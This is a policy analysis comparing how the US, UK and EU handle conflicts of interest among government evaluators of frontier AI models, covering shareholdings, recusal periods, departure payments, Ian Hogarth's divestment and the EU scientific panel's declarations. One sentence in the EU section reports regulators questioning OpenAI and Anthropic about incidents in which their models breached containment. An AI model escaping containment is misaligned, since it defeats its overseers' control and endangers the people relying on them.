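A dispute at the Interior Department shows why records matter. Matthew Giacona, a senior official at the bureau that manages offshore drilling, had come from NOIA, an offshore energy trade association. In a letter to the department's inspector general, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats cited an ethics official's March 2025 email restricting his work on matters affecting NOIA until March 2026. Without that email, Congress would have found it much harder to work out what he had to avoid. The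 Democrats argued that NOIA's interests were inseparable from those of members such as Chevron. *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the inspector general cleared an official over work involving his former oil industry employer, apparently in the same case. The inspector general's office had come under scrutiny because a political appointee had joined it, but its former leader told Newhouse that the outcome "seems legitimate".

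The argument about NOIA's members could also arise in AI. An evaluator who came from a trade association funded by labs would have a covered relationship with the association, but not automatically with each lab that funds it.

The offices that give this advice have also lost staff. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies*, the executive branch now has 274 fewer full-time ethics officials than before 2025, and 40% of ethics offices reported that they need more resources. The center also found that political appointees held 20% of agencies' top ethics posts in 2025, up from 14%. These figures cover the whole executive branch and don't show that anyone has mishandled a case at CAISI. But an unwritten approval is harder to trust if a political appointee runs the office that gave it.

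Outside review of financial disclosures is mostly limited to top officials. An ethics office spokeswoman said that about 27,000 people file public disclosure forms and that it considers only 1,100 of them for a second review, mostly cabinet secretaries and department heads, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*.

### Testing one lab or writing the test for all of them

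The impartiality rule covers only matters that involve specific parties. In one of the office's examples, a Labor Department employee helps draft a safety law for all employers with five or more staff. The employee's spouse works for a large corporation that the law would affect, but the employee may keep working on the law because it does not involve specific parties.

A former lab researcher who has sold their shares could therefore start drafting a method for testing every lab's models on their first day at CAISI, even if they left one of those labs only a month before. The rule would stop them from helping to run that method on their former employer's models.

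This makes sense if the main worry is favouritism towards one company, because a general method affects all labs and more people usually see it before anyone uses it. But a method can also favour one lab. Suppose one lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another relies on a separate filter to block dangerous answers. A method that tests the models without their filters would make the second lab's product look much less safe than it is. A researcher from the first lab might choose that method in good faith, after years of thinking of safety as a property of the model itself. The choice would affect every test that used the method, whereas a biased reading of one result would affect only one report.

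An agency can deal with this without a new rule, because supervisors may keep an evaluator off work over concerns that the impartiality rule does not cover. CAISI could also have people from different labs review each method. The line between writing a general method and testing a particular lab's model is not always clear. If a team writes a "general" method mainly to test one lab's forthcoming model, an ethics official could reasonably treat the drafting as part of that test.

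### Payments from the lab on the way out

Section 2635.503 deals with gifts to people who leave for government, which it calls "covered payments". A payment counts if it is worth more than $10,000, the employer decided on it after learning that the person was a candidate for a government job or had accepted one, and it falls outside a "qualifying program". The payment can be cash, shares or anything else of value. Recipients must then stay out of party matters involving the former employer for two years from the day they receive it.

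A qualifying program is a pay or benefits plan that does not favour people entering government. It is normally in writing, but an unwritten practice can qualify if the company has made similar payments to other people who left. In one of the regulation's examples, a company's vice president becomes an ambassador and receives the regular severance pay set out in the bylaws, plus $50,000 that the board approves as a thank-you. The severance pay is not a covered payment, but the $50,000 is, because other departing officers did not receive similar payments.

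Labs are most likely to trigger this rule with unvested shares. Suppose a researcher has 1,500 unvested shares and tells the lab that she is joining CAISSI. She would normally lose them all, but the lab lets 500 vest early as a goodwill gesture, worth $41,500 at $83 a share. If the lab has no written scheme that allows this and has not done it for other departing employees, she has received a covered payment. Selling the shares immediately would not shorten the two years.

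At that price, the lab could have vested 120 shares early, worth $9,960, without triggering the rule, but one more share would have brought the total to $10,043. The lab could also have adopted a written plan that let everyone who leaves after two years keep some unvested shares. A plan that rewarded only people entering public service would be riskier, and the Office of Government Ethics advises ethics officials to look closely at such selective benefits.

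The agency head, or a delegate, can waive the two-year recusal in writing, but only if the payment is too small to make a reasonable person doubt the recipient's impartiality. Unlike an authorisation under the one-year rule, this waiver cannot be based on the agency's need for the evaluator, so being CAISI's only expert on biological weapons would not qualify the researcher for one.

If the money arrives after the person has started government work, the payment may also be a crime. Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, including supplements to a federal employee's salary for that work. A lab that offered to cover the gap between a researcher's old salary and her government pay would break the law, as would the researcher if she accepted. The ban does not apply to special government employees. Ordinary severance pay or a bonus earned before leaving is usually acceptable, but ethics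 officials have to check that it isn't a disguised supplement. Early vesting after she joined CAISI would need review under both section 209 and the covered payment rule.

### No pledge for political appointees

Older guidance describes a stricter rule for political appointees that no longer applies. President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge barred appointees, for two years after their appointment, from party matters involving anyone they had worked for in the two years before the appointment. The pledge also banned payments that a former employer gave only to people entering government, with no $10,000 threshold.

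President Trump revoked the Biden pledge and had not replaced it by February 2026 (Headley, *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse*, 2026) or by late August (Raw Story, *'Red flashing lights'*, 2026). The ethics office's August 2024 guide to employment interests still describes the pledge, so a new appointee who relied on the guide would expect a restriction that no longer applies.

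Career researchers never had to sign the pledge, so its end mainly affects CAISI's leadership. A director who came from a lab as a political appointee would now be subject to the one-year rule and could ask for an authorisation. Collin Burns, who was briefly CAISI's director, would have needed an authorisation to work on tests of Anthropic's models if he had left Anthropic within the previous year.

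### One researcher's dates

The dates below are for an invented researcher, Ruth Ames, who moves from a publicly traded lab to a permanent career post at CAISI. She has 2,500 vested shares and 1,500 unvested ones, and the example assumes the price stays at $83.

| Date | What happens | What it means for her work |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Ames accepts the CAISSI job and tells the lab | Any special payment the lab now decides on may be a covered payment |
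| 29 January 2027 | The lab vests 500 of her shares early, outside any qualifying program | The two-year recusal starts to run |
| 26 February 2027 | She leaves the lab and forfeits her other 1,000 unvested shares | The one-year period starts to run |
| 5 April 2027 | She joins CAISSI with 3,000 shares worth $249,000 | Section 208 bars her from testing the lab's models, and probably from testing close rivals' models or drafting guidelines for frontier developers |
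| 10 May 2027 | She sells all her shares | She can test rivals' models and write general methods, but not test her old lab's models |
| 26 February 2028 | The one-year period ends | The early vesting still keeps her away from her old lab's models |
| 29 January 2029 | The two-year recusal ends | She can test her old lab's models |

By then Ames will have worked at CAISSI for almost 22 months. Without the early vesting, she could have tested her old lab's models 11 months sooner, or even earlier with an authorisation. If she had no other tie to the lab, CAISSI would have lost those 11 months of her help because she accepted $41,500 of shares.

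## How does the UK deal with evaluators' shares and past employers?

If Ruth Ames had joined AISI instead, no British rule would have capped the value of her shares or set a waiting period before she could test her old lab's models. Her line manager would normally have decided both matters. The manager would have had to end any actual conflict of interest but could have chosen how to do so.

### Where the duties come from

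The Civil Service Code, which is based on the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Section 4.3 of the Civil Service Management Code sets more specific standards of propriety, and each department writes its own policy to match. The Cabinet Office's guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, first published in June 2022, gives the detail on shares and past jobs. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), 71% of the public bodies it surveyed had changed their systems in response to the guidance.

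The guidance covers permanent and fixed-term civil servants of every grade, and departments should follow a similar process for people who arrive on secondment. It therefore applies to AISI's employees, whichever department they belong to. Ministers decided in July 2026 to break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI, and to move the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

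Non-executive board members come under a separate code, which DSIT applied to AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires them to declare relevant interests publicly and to stay out of any discussion or decision in which they have a financial interest. Breaking the code breaches their terms of appointment. Civil servants have no equivalent duty to declare their shares publicly.

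### What staff declare, and who decides

A successful candidate must declare every relevant outside interest before the department makes a job offer. For someone from a lab, the two most important categories are shares in a business that the new team deals with, and earlier jobs or close working relationships that bear on the new role. The guidance treats past jobs as most relevant on entry and in the "early years" of a civil service career, but does not define that period.

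Staff must also consider the interests of close family and close friends, as far as they can reasonably know about them. The American list of covered relationships leaves out friends. An AISI evaluator whose best friend runs a lab's safety team should declare the friendship if it could affect their objectivity.

Staff must update their declarations when they change roles or acquire a new interest, for example when a partner takes a job at a lab. Senior civil servants also confirm every year that theirs are up to date, and the department's audit and risk committee scrutinises these declarations.

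The line manager first decides whether a declared interest is relevant, then whether it is an actual, potential or perceived conflict. An actual conflict must end, and the manager can change the person's responsibilities, keep them out of the decision, or have them sell the shares or give up an outside role. A potential or perceived conflict may continue if the manager adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring or telling the others involved about the interest.

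The Cabinet Office advises managers to consider how they would explain the decision to a judge and how it would look to a member of the public. It also considers it good practice for a second colleague to check the plan. If the manager and the employee cannot agree, the case can go as high as the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official.

Managers must document their assessment and the agreed action, whereas the American rules often require no written record. If managers followed the guidance, an auditor with access to AISI's files should be able to tell who stayed out of which test.

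### How much depends on the manager

Ames arrived with $249,000 of shares in her old lab. If she tested that lab's models while she still owned the shares, almost any manager would have to call it an actual conflict. The guidance would allow one manager to ask her to sell the shares and another to let her keep them all but give her other labs' models to test.

Her position is less clear if the work concerns a rival lab. A manager could keep her away from that test too, reasoning that a bad result for the rival would raise the value of her shares. A more lenient manager could call the conflict merely perceived and ask a colleague to check her conclusions. The definitions allow both readings, because a conflict is actual if there is any risk that an existing interest "could" influence someone's judgement, and perceived if an interest could reasonably appear to influence it.

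The British rule is stricter than the American one in one respect, because the guidance provides no waiver for an actual conflict. But a manager who wants to keep someone on a test may be able to classify the conflict as potential or perceived instead.

The American rules and the British guidance differ most once an evaluator no longer holds the shares. Under the American rules, Ames had to wait until January 2029 to test her old lab's models. The British guidance sets no fixed waiting period, so her manager could let her test them in her first week, with a second scientist reviewing the work, or could keep her from testing them for three years.

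This flexibility helps a small technical team. A manager who understands the test can let a former lab employee explain how a safeguard works while someone else chooses the attacks and scores the results. Managers can also ignore trivial holdings, so the UK approach is less harsh than the American rule on unlisted stock.

But the manager often needs the test finished, and at AISI the manager may have come from the same lab. The guidance allows an independent decision-maker in some cases, and a senior official, usually the human resources director, is supposed to keep decisions consistent across the department. Neither safeguard guarantees that someone outside the team will review a given case. It is reasonable for managers to decide cases involving small ties, but someone with no stake in the testing schedule should decide any case involving a holding worth more than a year's salary.

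### What a breach costs and what becomes public

An official who fails to declare a relevant interest may face disciplinary action. The guidance does not create a criminal offence like the one in section 208.

Criminal law still applies if an evaluator trades on what they learn, because insider dealing is an offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1993. The Cabinet Office also tells staff that they may need to declare interests that would let them profit from confidential information. An evaluator who found a serious flaw in a listed lab's unreleased model and sold their shares before the news came out could be committing insider dealing. Keeping the shares and writing a softer report would probably not be an offence under that law, although it could do more harm to the evaluation.

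Departments publish very little of what staff declare. They must publish the relevant interests of the permanent secretary and of senior civil servants who sit on the departmental board. They must also list paid outside work by any senior civil servant, as the Cabinet Office does for its own staff in its *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment*. Shareholdings don't count as employment, so if one of AISI's senior scientists owned £200,000 of a lab's shares and also taught a paid evening class, the register of outside work would list only the class.

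### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Hogarth was an active investor in AI companies when he became chair of AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in June 2023. That September, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked DSIT how it was handling his conflicts of interest. Munby (2023), then the department's permanent secretary, replied in October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures they had agreed. She declined to publish it because it was commercially sensitive. She also wrote that they were still putting measures in place for his individual holdings, four months after he started work.

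DSIT later disclosed much more. The February 2025 version of its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope and one that did not but that Hogarth sold anyway.

| Company | What it does | Within scope? | What happened to the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude models | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | Researches AI safety | Yes | Sold |
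| Lakera | Protects AI applications from attack | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Develops image-generation models | Yes | Kept, with an arrangement to prevent personal gain |
| Faculty | Builds and advises on AI systems | No | Sold |

Unusually, Hogarth and the department based the sale price on what the shares were worth when he became chair, rather than on the day of the sale. If a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £160,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. He would have received the same amount if its value had fallen to £70,000, so nothing the taskforce did after his appointment could change what he received.

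Fixing the sale price on the first day is a good solution for unlisted shares, which can be slow to sell. It removes most of the financial incentive immediately, even while the evaluator still legally owns the shares. But it requires a buyer who will accept the old price, and the seller may give up a large profit if the company is growing quickly. The register does not name Hogarth's buyers or give the dates and values of the sales, so outsiders can't tell how long he held the shares as chair or who gained from any rise in their value.

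The Stability AI arrangement is harder to assess. Hogarth will receive "no personal financial gain" from the shares, but DSIT does not explain how this works or who will benefit instead. If he has given up only the profit, he could still lose his original investment, so he would still have a smaller interest in the company's survival. If he has given up all the proceeds, he has no financial interest left.

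Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. Procurement is only a small part of a testing body's work, and the published agreement includes no similar promise about model tests. The board members' code keeps members out of any matter in which they have a financial interest, so it would have kept Hogarth out of matters involving Anthropic while he owned its shares. Once he had sold them, neither that rule nor the published agreement would have stopped him from overseeing a test of an Anthropic model.

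He remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, throughout. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. A similar limit covers his own direct economic interests in such companies, but it exempts funds in which he is a minority passive investor, so he can still have some indirect exposure to AI companies. He also promised not to pass non-public information from his government role to his outside interests, but nobody can easily check whether knowledge of unreleased models has influenced an investor's view of a start-up.

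The agreement dealt well with the most serious problem, which was that the chair of a body that tests Anthropic's models owned part of Anthropic. It could not remove his relationships with founders he had backed or his professional interest in the AI industry doing well. AISI wanted him partly for the experience that came with those ties, so avoiding them completely would have meant choosing someone else.

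Readers of the register also have to trust DSIT's judgement about what was in scope. The department does not list some other investments held by Hogarth and his wife because it considered them unrelated to AISI's work. A public register can also omit interests that an official has declared privately. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that DSIT left commercially sensitive investments out of its entry for the government adviser Matt Clifford.

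The February 2025 version gives 9 December 2025 as the end of Hogarth's term, but the AI Security Institute still listed him as chair in June 2026. The published entry does not show whether the same conditions continued after December, or who took over responsibility for them when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office.

### What is public about AISI's own staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't publish which of the researchers who run its tests still own shares in labs they used to work for, or which tests they stay out of. It doesn't publish this for senior scientists either, such as Geoffrey Irving, whom its website calls its former chief scientist.

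Two recruitment adverts from the AI Security Institute did not mention shares or conflicts of interest. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which had a June 2026 deadline, was for a team that works directly with labs' safety teams and reviews their risk assessments. It did mention criminal record checks, security clearance and a database of people dismissed for fraud. *Research Scientist, AISI* was a broader advert for researchers on £85,000 to £135,000 a year.

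The AI Security Institute's advert for a new co-leader, *Chief Research Officer*, was similar. The institute offered at least £230,000 a year for someone to set its technical direction and represent the government in dealings with labs. It asked for "the intellectual rigour and independence required of a public institution", but the advert didn't explain what this meant for a candidate who owned lab equity.

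AISI may still address the issue despite these omissions. The Cabinet Office guidance requires departments to discuss potential conflicts with successful candidates after the interview, and fuller terms of employment usually come in separate documents. But under the guidance, departments should also make clear during recruitment that this discussion will happen. A researcher with a large holding of unlisted shares might want to know before applying, since the job could require a sale that the lab won't allow.

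Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported in 2023 that DSIT had not answered when asked whether Paul Christiano, then part of the taskforce, still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and later led AI safety at the American centre. The article was hostile to the taskforce, and DSIT's failure to answer is not evidence that he had such an interest. The question was still fair, because he was advising a government on his former employer's technology. The taskforce said publicly that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy and, when they ended, with the Business Appointment Rules, which govern later jobs.

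Freedom of information requests are unlikely to reveal much about individuals. In its *Response* (2024) to a request about two people with government roles who owned shares in Faculty, DSIT withheld the value of individuals' shareholdings and the names of officials below the senior civil service as personal data. A request for the size of a named AISI researcher's shareholding would probably fail for the same reason.

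A request for totals would be more likely to succeed, since AISI could say how many evaluators own shares in a lab without naming anyone. But it might still fail. When the same requester asked how many potential conflicts DSIT had identified for one adviser, DSIT replied that it did not hold a calculated total. AISI's managers should have individual records, but no one may have added them up.

No freedom of information release, parliamentary answer or departmental register appears to give even basic figures for AISI's technical staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many own lab shares, how often managers require them to sell, or whether a former lab employee has led a test of that lab's models.

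### Suzanne Ashman's declaration

A published declaration can contain very little, as an appointment at another government AI body shows. In May 2026, Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British AI companies. Sovereign AI (2026) described her as a former general partner at the venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Latitude who had spent a decade backing British technology founders.

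Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) covers Ashman's interests in two sentences. She stays out of decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests, and she agreed the details with DSIT's permanent secretary. The declaration names no companies, shareholdings or specific decisions. Narayan (2026) gave almost the same assurance, without further detail, in *Sovereign AI Fund*, a minister's written answer to Parliament.

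Ashman has considerable power over individual companies, though she does not evaluate AI models. She chairs a committee that can approve investments up to a set limit and reports to two boards each month. If a start-up that LocalGlobe had backed applied for money, the public could not tell from the declaration whether she had to step aside.

The Hogarth register is much more useful, because it names the companies, the sales and the basis for the price. This is partly because Hogarth's code requires a public declaration, while Ashman is a civil servant whose shareholdings the department does not have to publish. But the government can choose to give more detail. In a letter about Matt Clifford, McDonald (2026), the science minister, named Anthropic and listed the decisions Clifford had to avoid.

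AISI's chief research officer is a senior civil servant, so someone could move from a lab into that post, keep shares in the lab with a manager's approval, and never appear in a public register of shareholdings.

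## What does the EU require of AI Office staff and outside experts?

The EU bars AI Office staff from keeping shares in a lab if the holding might impair their independence, but it sets no numerical threshold. Outside experts who advise the office can keep their shares, though they must publicly declare any stake worth more than €10,000. A conflict of interest can do more legal damage in the EU than in the US or UK, because the Commission can fine a lab, and a lab that wants to overturn a fine has good reason to look into the backgrounds of the people who tested its model.

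### The AI Office's own staff

The Staff Regulations are the EU's employment law for its permanent officials. The ethics rules in the regulations also apply to temporary and contract staff employed under the *Conditions of Employment of Other Servants of the European Union*. A specialist on a short contract therefore has the same duties as a career official to avoid conflicts of interest.

Under Article 11, candidates must report any actual or potential conflict on a special form before the Commission hires them. The appointing authority, which makes staffing decisions for the institution, must then address the conflict in a reasoned opinion and can attach conditions to the job. Officials who return from personal leave go through the same check, according to *THE OFFICI@L Legal newsletter 107* (2026), published by Renouveau & Démocratie, a Commission staff union. Someone who spent a year's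 leave working at a lab would have to fill in the form again.

Article 11a bars serving officials from dealing with any matter in which they have a direct or indirect personal interest, particularly a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. An official who receives such a case must tell the appointing authority immediately, and the authority can reassign it.

Like the British guidance, the Staff Regulations set no waiting period for work on a former employer's affairs, so the Commission would decide when someone like Ruth Ames could test her old lab's models. The reasoned opinion should at least leave a record of the decision, but the Commission does not routinely publish these opinions.

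Under Article 12b, staff need permission for any outside activity, paid or unpaid. A Commission decision of June 2018 exempts only activities that are purely leisure, according to Renouveau & Démocratie's *The OFFICI@L Legal newsletter 111* (2026). New recruits need permission even to continue activities they had already started, according to the union's *OFFICI@L Legal Newsletter 106* (2026). A researcher would need permission, for example, to help former colleagues at a lab maintain a set of test questions, even unpaid and at weekends. The Commission may refuse only if the activity would interfere with the official's duties or conflict with the institution's interests.

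Under Article 13, officials must also tell the Commission if their spouse has a paid job. If the job is incompatible with the official's own and the spouse does not give it up by a set deadline, the Commission decides whether to move the official to another post. This rule is broader than section 208, which does not always cover a spouse's salary. An evaluator whose husband works at the French lab Mistral would have to report his job even if he owned no shares in the company.

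Breaking these rules can cost an official their job, but the Staff Regulations create no criminal offence like the one in section 208.

### "Of such kind or magnitude"

The EU's main rule on shares, the third paragraph of Article 11a, bars officials from keeping or acquiring an interest "of such kind or magnitude as might impair" their independence in their duties. The ban covers interests in companies that are subject to the institution's authority or have dealings with it. The AI Act gives the Commission authority over labs that offer general-purpose models in the EU, so the rule clearly applies to shares in those labs.

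Article 11a has no equivalent of the American $15,000 limit. "Magnitude" refers to the size of the stake, and the appointing authority can consider how much the money matters to the owner. "Kind" allows the authority to treat holdings of equal value differently. It could treat €10,000 of options as more serious than €10,000 of ordinary shares, and a stake of the same size held through a broad index fund as hardly mattering.

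Whether an official may keep a holding also depends on the official's duties. Someone who negotiates the Commission's office leases could probably keep a holding that would be unacceptable for someone who signs off on model tests.

Unlike the American rules, this standard lets the Commission ignore trivial holdings of unlisted stock. But a candidate can't know before applying whether €12,000 of shares will be a problem, two managers could reach different conclusions about the same holding, and an outsider has nothing to check either conclusion against.

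An institution can reduce the uncertainty by writing its own detailed rules. The European Medicines Agency (2025), the EU's drug regulator, did so in a decision on the declared interests of staff and job candidates, based on Articles 11, 11a and 13. The AI Office does not appear to have published anything comparable. Such rules would be fairly easy to write, because the office supervises only a few leading labs and could list the companies whose shares its evaluators may not own.

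Ames's $249,000 of shares would be too much on almost any reading. The Commission would probably tell her to sell them before she started, and the Staff Regulations have no equivalent of the American certificate that postpones the tax. If a lock-up prevented a sale, the Commission could keep her off her old lab's models, but that might not be enough, because the rule bans keeping the shares. The Commission would have to conclude that the shares no longer threatened her independence in her remaining work, which would be difficult if she still tested models from the lab's closest rivals.

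### Who can join the scientific panel?

The AI Office also relies on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 under Article 68 of the AI Act. Its members serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate models and can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

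The panel is already involved in enforcement. It contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 about incidents in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Article 68 requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) narrows this requirement. During their term, members may not be employees of a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

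The last condition matters because almost everybody has some contract with an AI company. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omitted it and excluded anyone "in a contractual relationship with a provider". Read literally, that would have ruled out any candidate with a ChatGPT subscription.

A past job at a lab does not disqualify a candidate. The call required candidates to be independent from the day they applied, so a researcher could resign from a lab on a Friday and apply on the Monday. Owning a lab's shares does not automatically disqualify a candidate either. But if a lab lets a former employee's shares keep vesting, the two still have a contract whose value depends on the lab's success, and the Commission would struggle to call that person independent.

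The test is also unclear about experts whose employers work for labs. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI. The regulation refers to the expert's own contracts, not those of the expert's organisation. A researcher whose salary depends on a lab's repeat business could therefore pass the formal test despite having a considerable interest in pleasing that lab. The Commission can still treat such a tie as a conflict of interest if the expert declares it.

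### What panel members declare

Every applicant had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission would not appoint anyone who refused. It covers, among other things:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years
- research funding in the past five years, including funding for the applicant's institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes
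- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect
- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents

The €10,000 figure is only a threshold for disclosure. An expert with €9,000 of a lab's shares does not have to list them under investments, although a final question about anything else that could undermine independence might still cover them. An expert with €200,000 of shares must declare them but may still join. According to the call, answering "yes" would not automatically disqualify applicants or limit their role.

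Commission officials then decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. Ames could join the panel and keep all her vested shares if the Commission agreed to keep her away from matters that affected her old lab. If she were an employee of the AI Office instead, she would probably have to sell the shares.

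The European Commission publishes the names of all 60 members on its website, and a single file of their biographies and declarations. It describes most of them as academics, with others in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. Several used to work at labs, including Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. All three left within the five years the form covers, so they had to declare those jobs.

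The declarations disclose less about panel members' finances than about their careers. The form has no column for the value of an investment, so a member can report owning shares in a lab without saying whether they are worth €11,000 or €1 million. The Commission also said it would ask search engines not to show the forms, so someone who searches for a member's name may not find the declaration unless they already know about the Commission's page.

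The final regulation also sets no fixed deadline for publication, requiring it only "without undue delay". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had proposed a limit of two weeks.

Even so, the public can learn far more about a panel member who spends a few days a year on advice than about a full-time AI Office official who tests models and drafts the findings. Panel members have to disclose more publicly, while the officials' conflict forms stay in their personnel files.

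### Managing conflicts or excluding them

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, share responsibility for identifying and managing conflicts of interest among the panel's experts. Both also need the experts' help. The regulation does not provide for outside review of the two bodies' decisions on conflicts.

Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. If a member takes a job at a lab, hides an interest or leaks confidential information, the Commission may, but need not, dismiss them and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

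The Commission must also consider conflicts when it assigns a task, for which it can choose a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. A separate rule applies when it appoints a panel member to evaluate a model. If the evaluation could compromise the member's impartiality in a task they already have on the panel, the Commission must give that task to someone else. For example, a member who is advising on whether a model poses a systemic risk might have to give up that work if the Commission asks them to test the model, but this rule would not stop them from running the test.

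Some campaigners wanted the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off its scientific panel. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI companies had funded so much academic research that the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts. They also warned that labs would challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a case that the drug company D&A Pharma brought against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency.

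*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues the opposite. Leading AI researchers often have some contact with industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work. The article considers such ties acceptable if enough panel members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

That answer is reasonable for decisions by the whole panel, but weak for tasks done by a rapporteur and two contributors. A formal alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 of the 60 members, so a few people with ties to one lab could not issue or block one alone. On a team of three, one person with a conflict would be a third of the team, and only those three can see confidential documents that the Commission obtains from a lab at the panel's request. The legal warning also applies most strongly here, since a lab would find it easier to attack the work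 of one compromised rapporteur than a vote of 60 people. A sensible compromise would be to admit experts with industry ties but never choose them for tasks that concern a lab they have worked for or own shares in, or one of its close rivals.

### National experts and contractors

The Commission also borrows staff from national governments. A ministry or public agency at home usually keeps paying these seconded national experts. Under the Commission's 2008 decision on secondments, both the expert and the employer must confirm in writing that they know of no reason why the expert should not do the proposed work. Experts must also declare their own and their close relatives' important financial interests.

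Ties to their home government may be a greater concern with these experts than shares. An evaluator lent to the AI Office by a French ministry might hesitate to criticise Mistral, which the French government has strongly supported, even if they had never worked for the company or owned its stock. The simplest remedy is to assign such evaluators to other companies' models.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, independent experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf must meet the same basic criteria as the scientific panel, including independence from AI providers. The independence requirement could exclude many of the best-qualified testing organisations, because they also work for labs.

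A company that only supplies the AI Office with test questions or software may not count as such an expert. In that case, the main safeguards are the contract and the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the Commission spends money. Before awarding a contract, the Commission must check that the bidder has no conflicting interests that could harm its work. The Commission's standard service contract requires the company to prevent conflicts, report any that arise and impose the same duties on its staff and subcontractors.

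The standard clause sets no limit on share ownership. If a contractor's engineer owned €150,000 of stock in a lab, the Commission would rely on the contractor to ask. A tender for model evaluations could fix this by requiring bidders to list every lab they have worked for and to collect declarations from the people who will do the testing.

The AI Office has been developing stricter criteria for the outside evaluators that labs themselves use. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says they should be free from the lab's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office could score its own contractors the same way, and it would be odd to hold them to a lower standard.

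### The complaint about the AI envoy

No public complaint appears to accuse an AI Office evaluator or a panel member of a conflict of interest. The closest case is that of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens' supervisory board. The Commission appointed him its special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. He advises on how to spread AI through European industry and does not test models. But Article 11 also applies to special advisers like him, so his case gives some evidence of how the Commission handles a conflict when it wants a particular person's expertise.

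Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment as AI envoy, arguing that nothing could mitigate the conflict of interest (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). Transparency International EU, one of the four, set out their concerns in a press release, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Besides his Siemens post, Snabe sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power systems for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, another of the groups, also alleged that he owned millions of euros of stock in AI companies.

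The Commission responded publicly to the criticism but gave few details. In *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, it said that it had carried out a "thorough assessment" before the appointment and found no conflict. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that Snabe would suspend his role on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027. Eunews (2026) reported that a spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but declined to describe them, citing data protection. Suspending his board roles would not change what Snabe stood to gain from any shares he owned.

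The Commission's assessment of a special adviser relies heavily on statements from the people who want the appointment. According to the European Ombudsman's description in an earlier inquiry, the adviser signs a declaration that there is no conflict of interest and lists their outside activities. The commissioner who wants the adviser, or the head of the commissioner's private office, signs a further assurance. The human resources department then checks these documents and can ask for more information.

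According to Euronews (2026), Brando Benifei and 40 other members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish its full conflict assessment and Snabe's declaration of interests, and to explain which matters he would have to stay out of. No formal answer appears to be public.

The campaign groups had not received a reply by 10 September either. That day the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to respond to the groups. The inquiry covers both the alleged conflict and the Commission's transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The Commission may well have imposed strict conditions on Snabe, but until it publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether he is following them.

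## May an evaluator leave for a lab?

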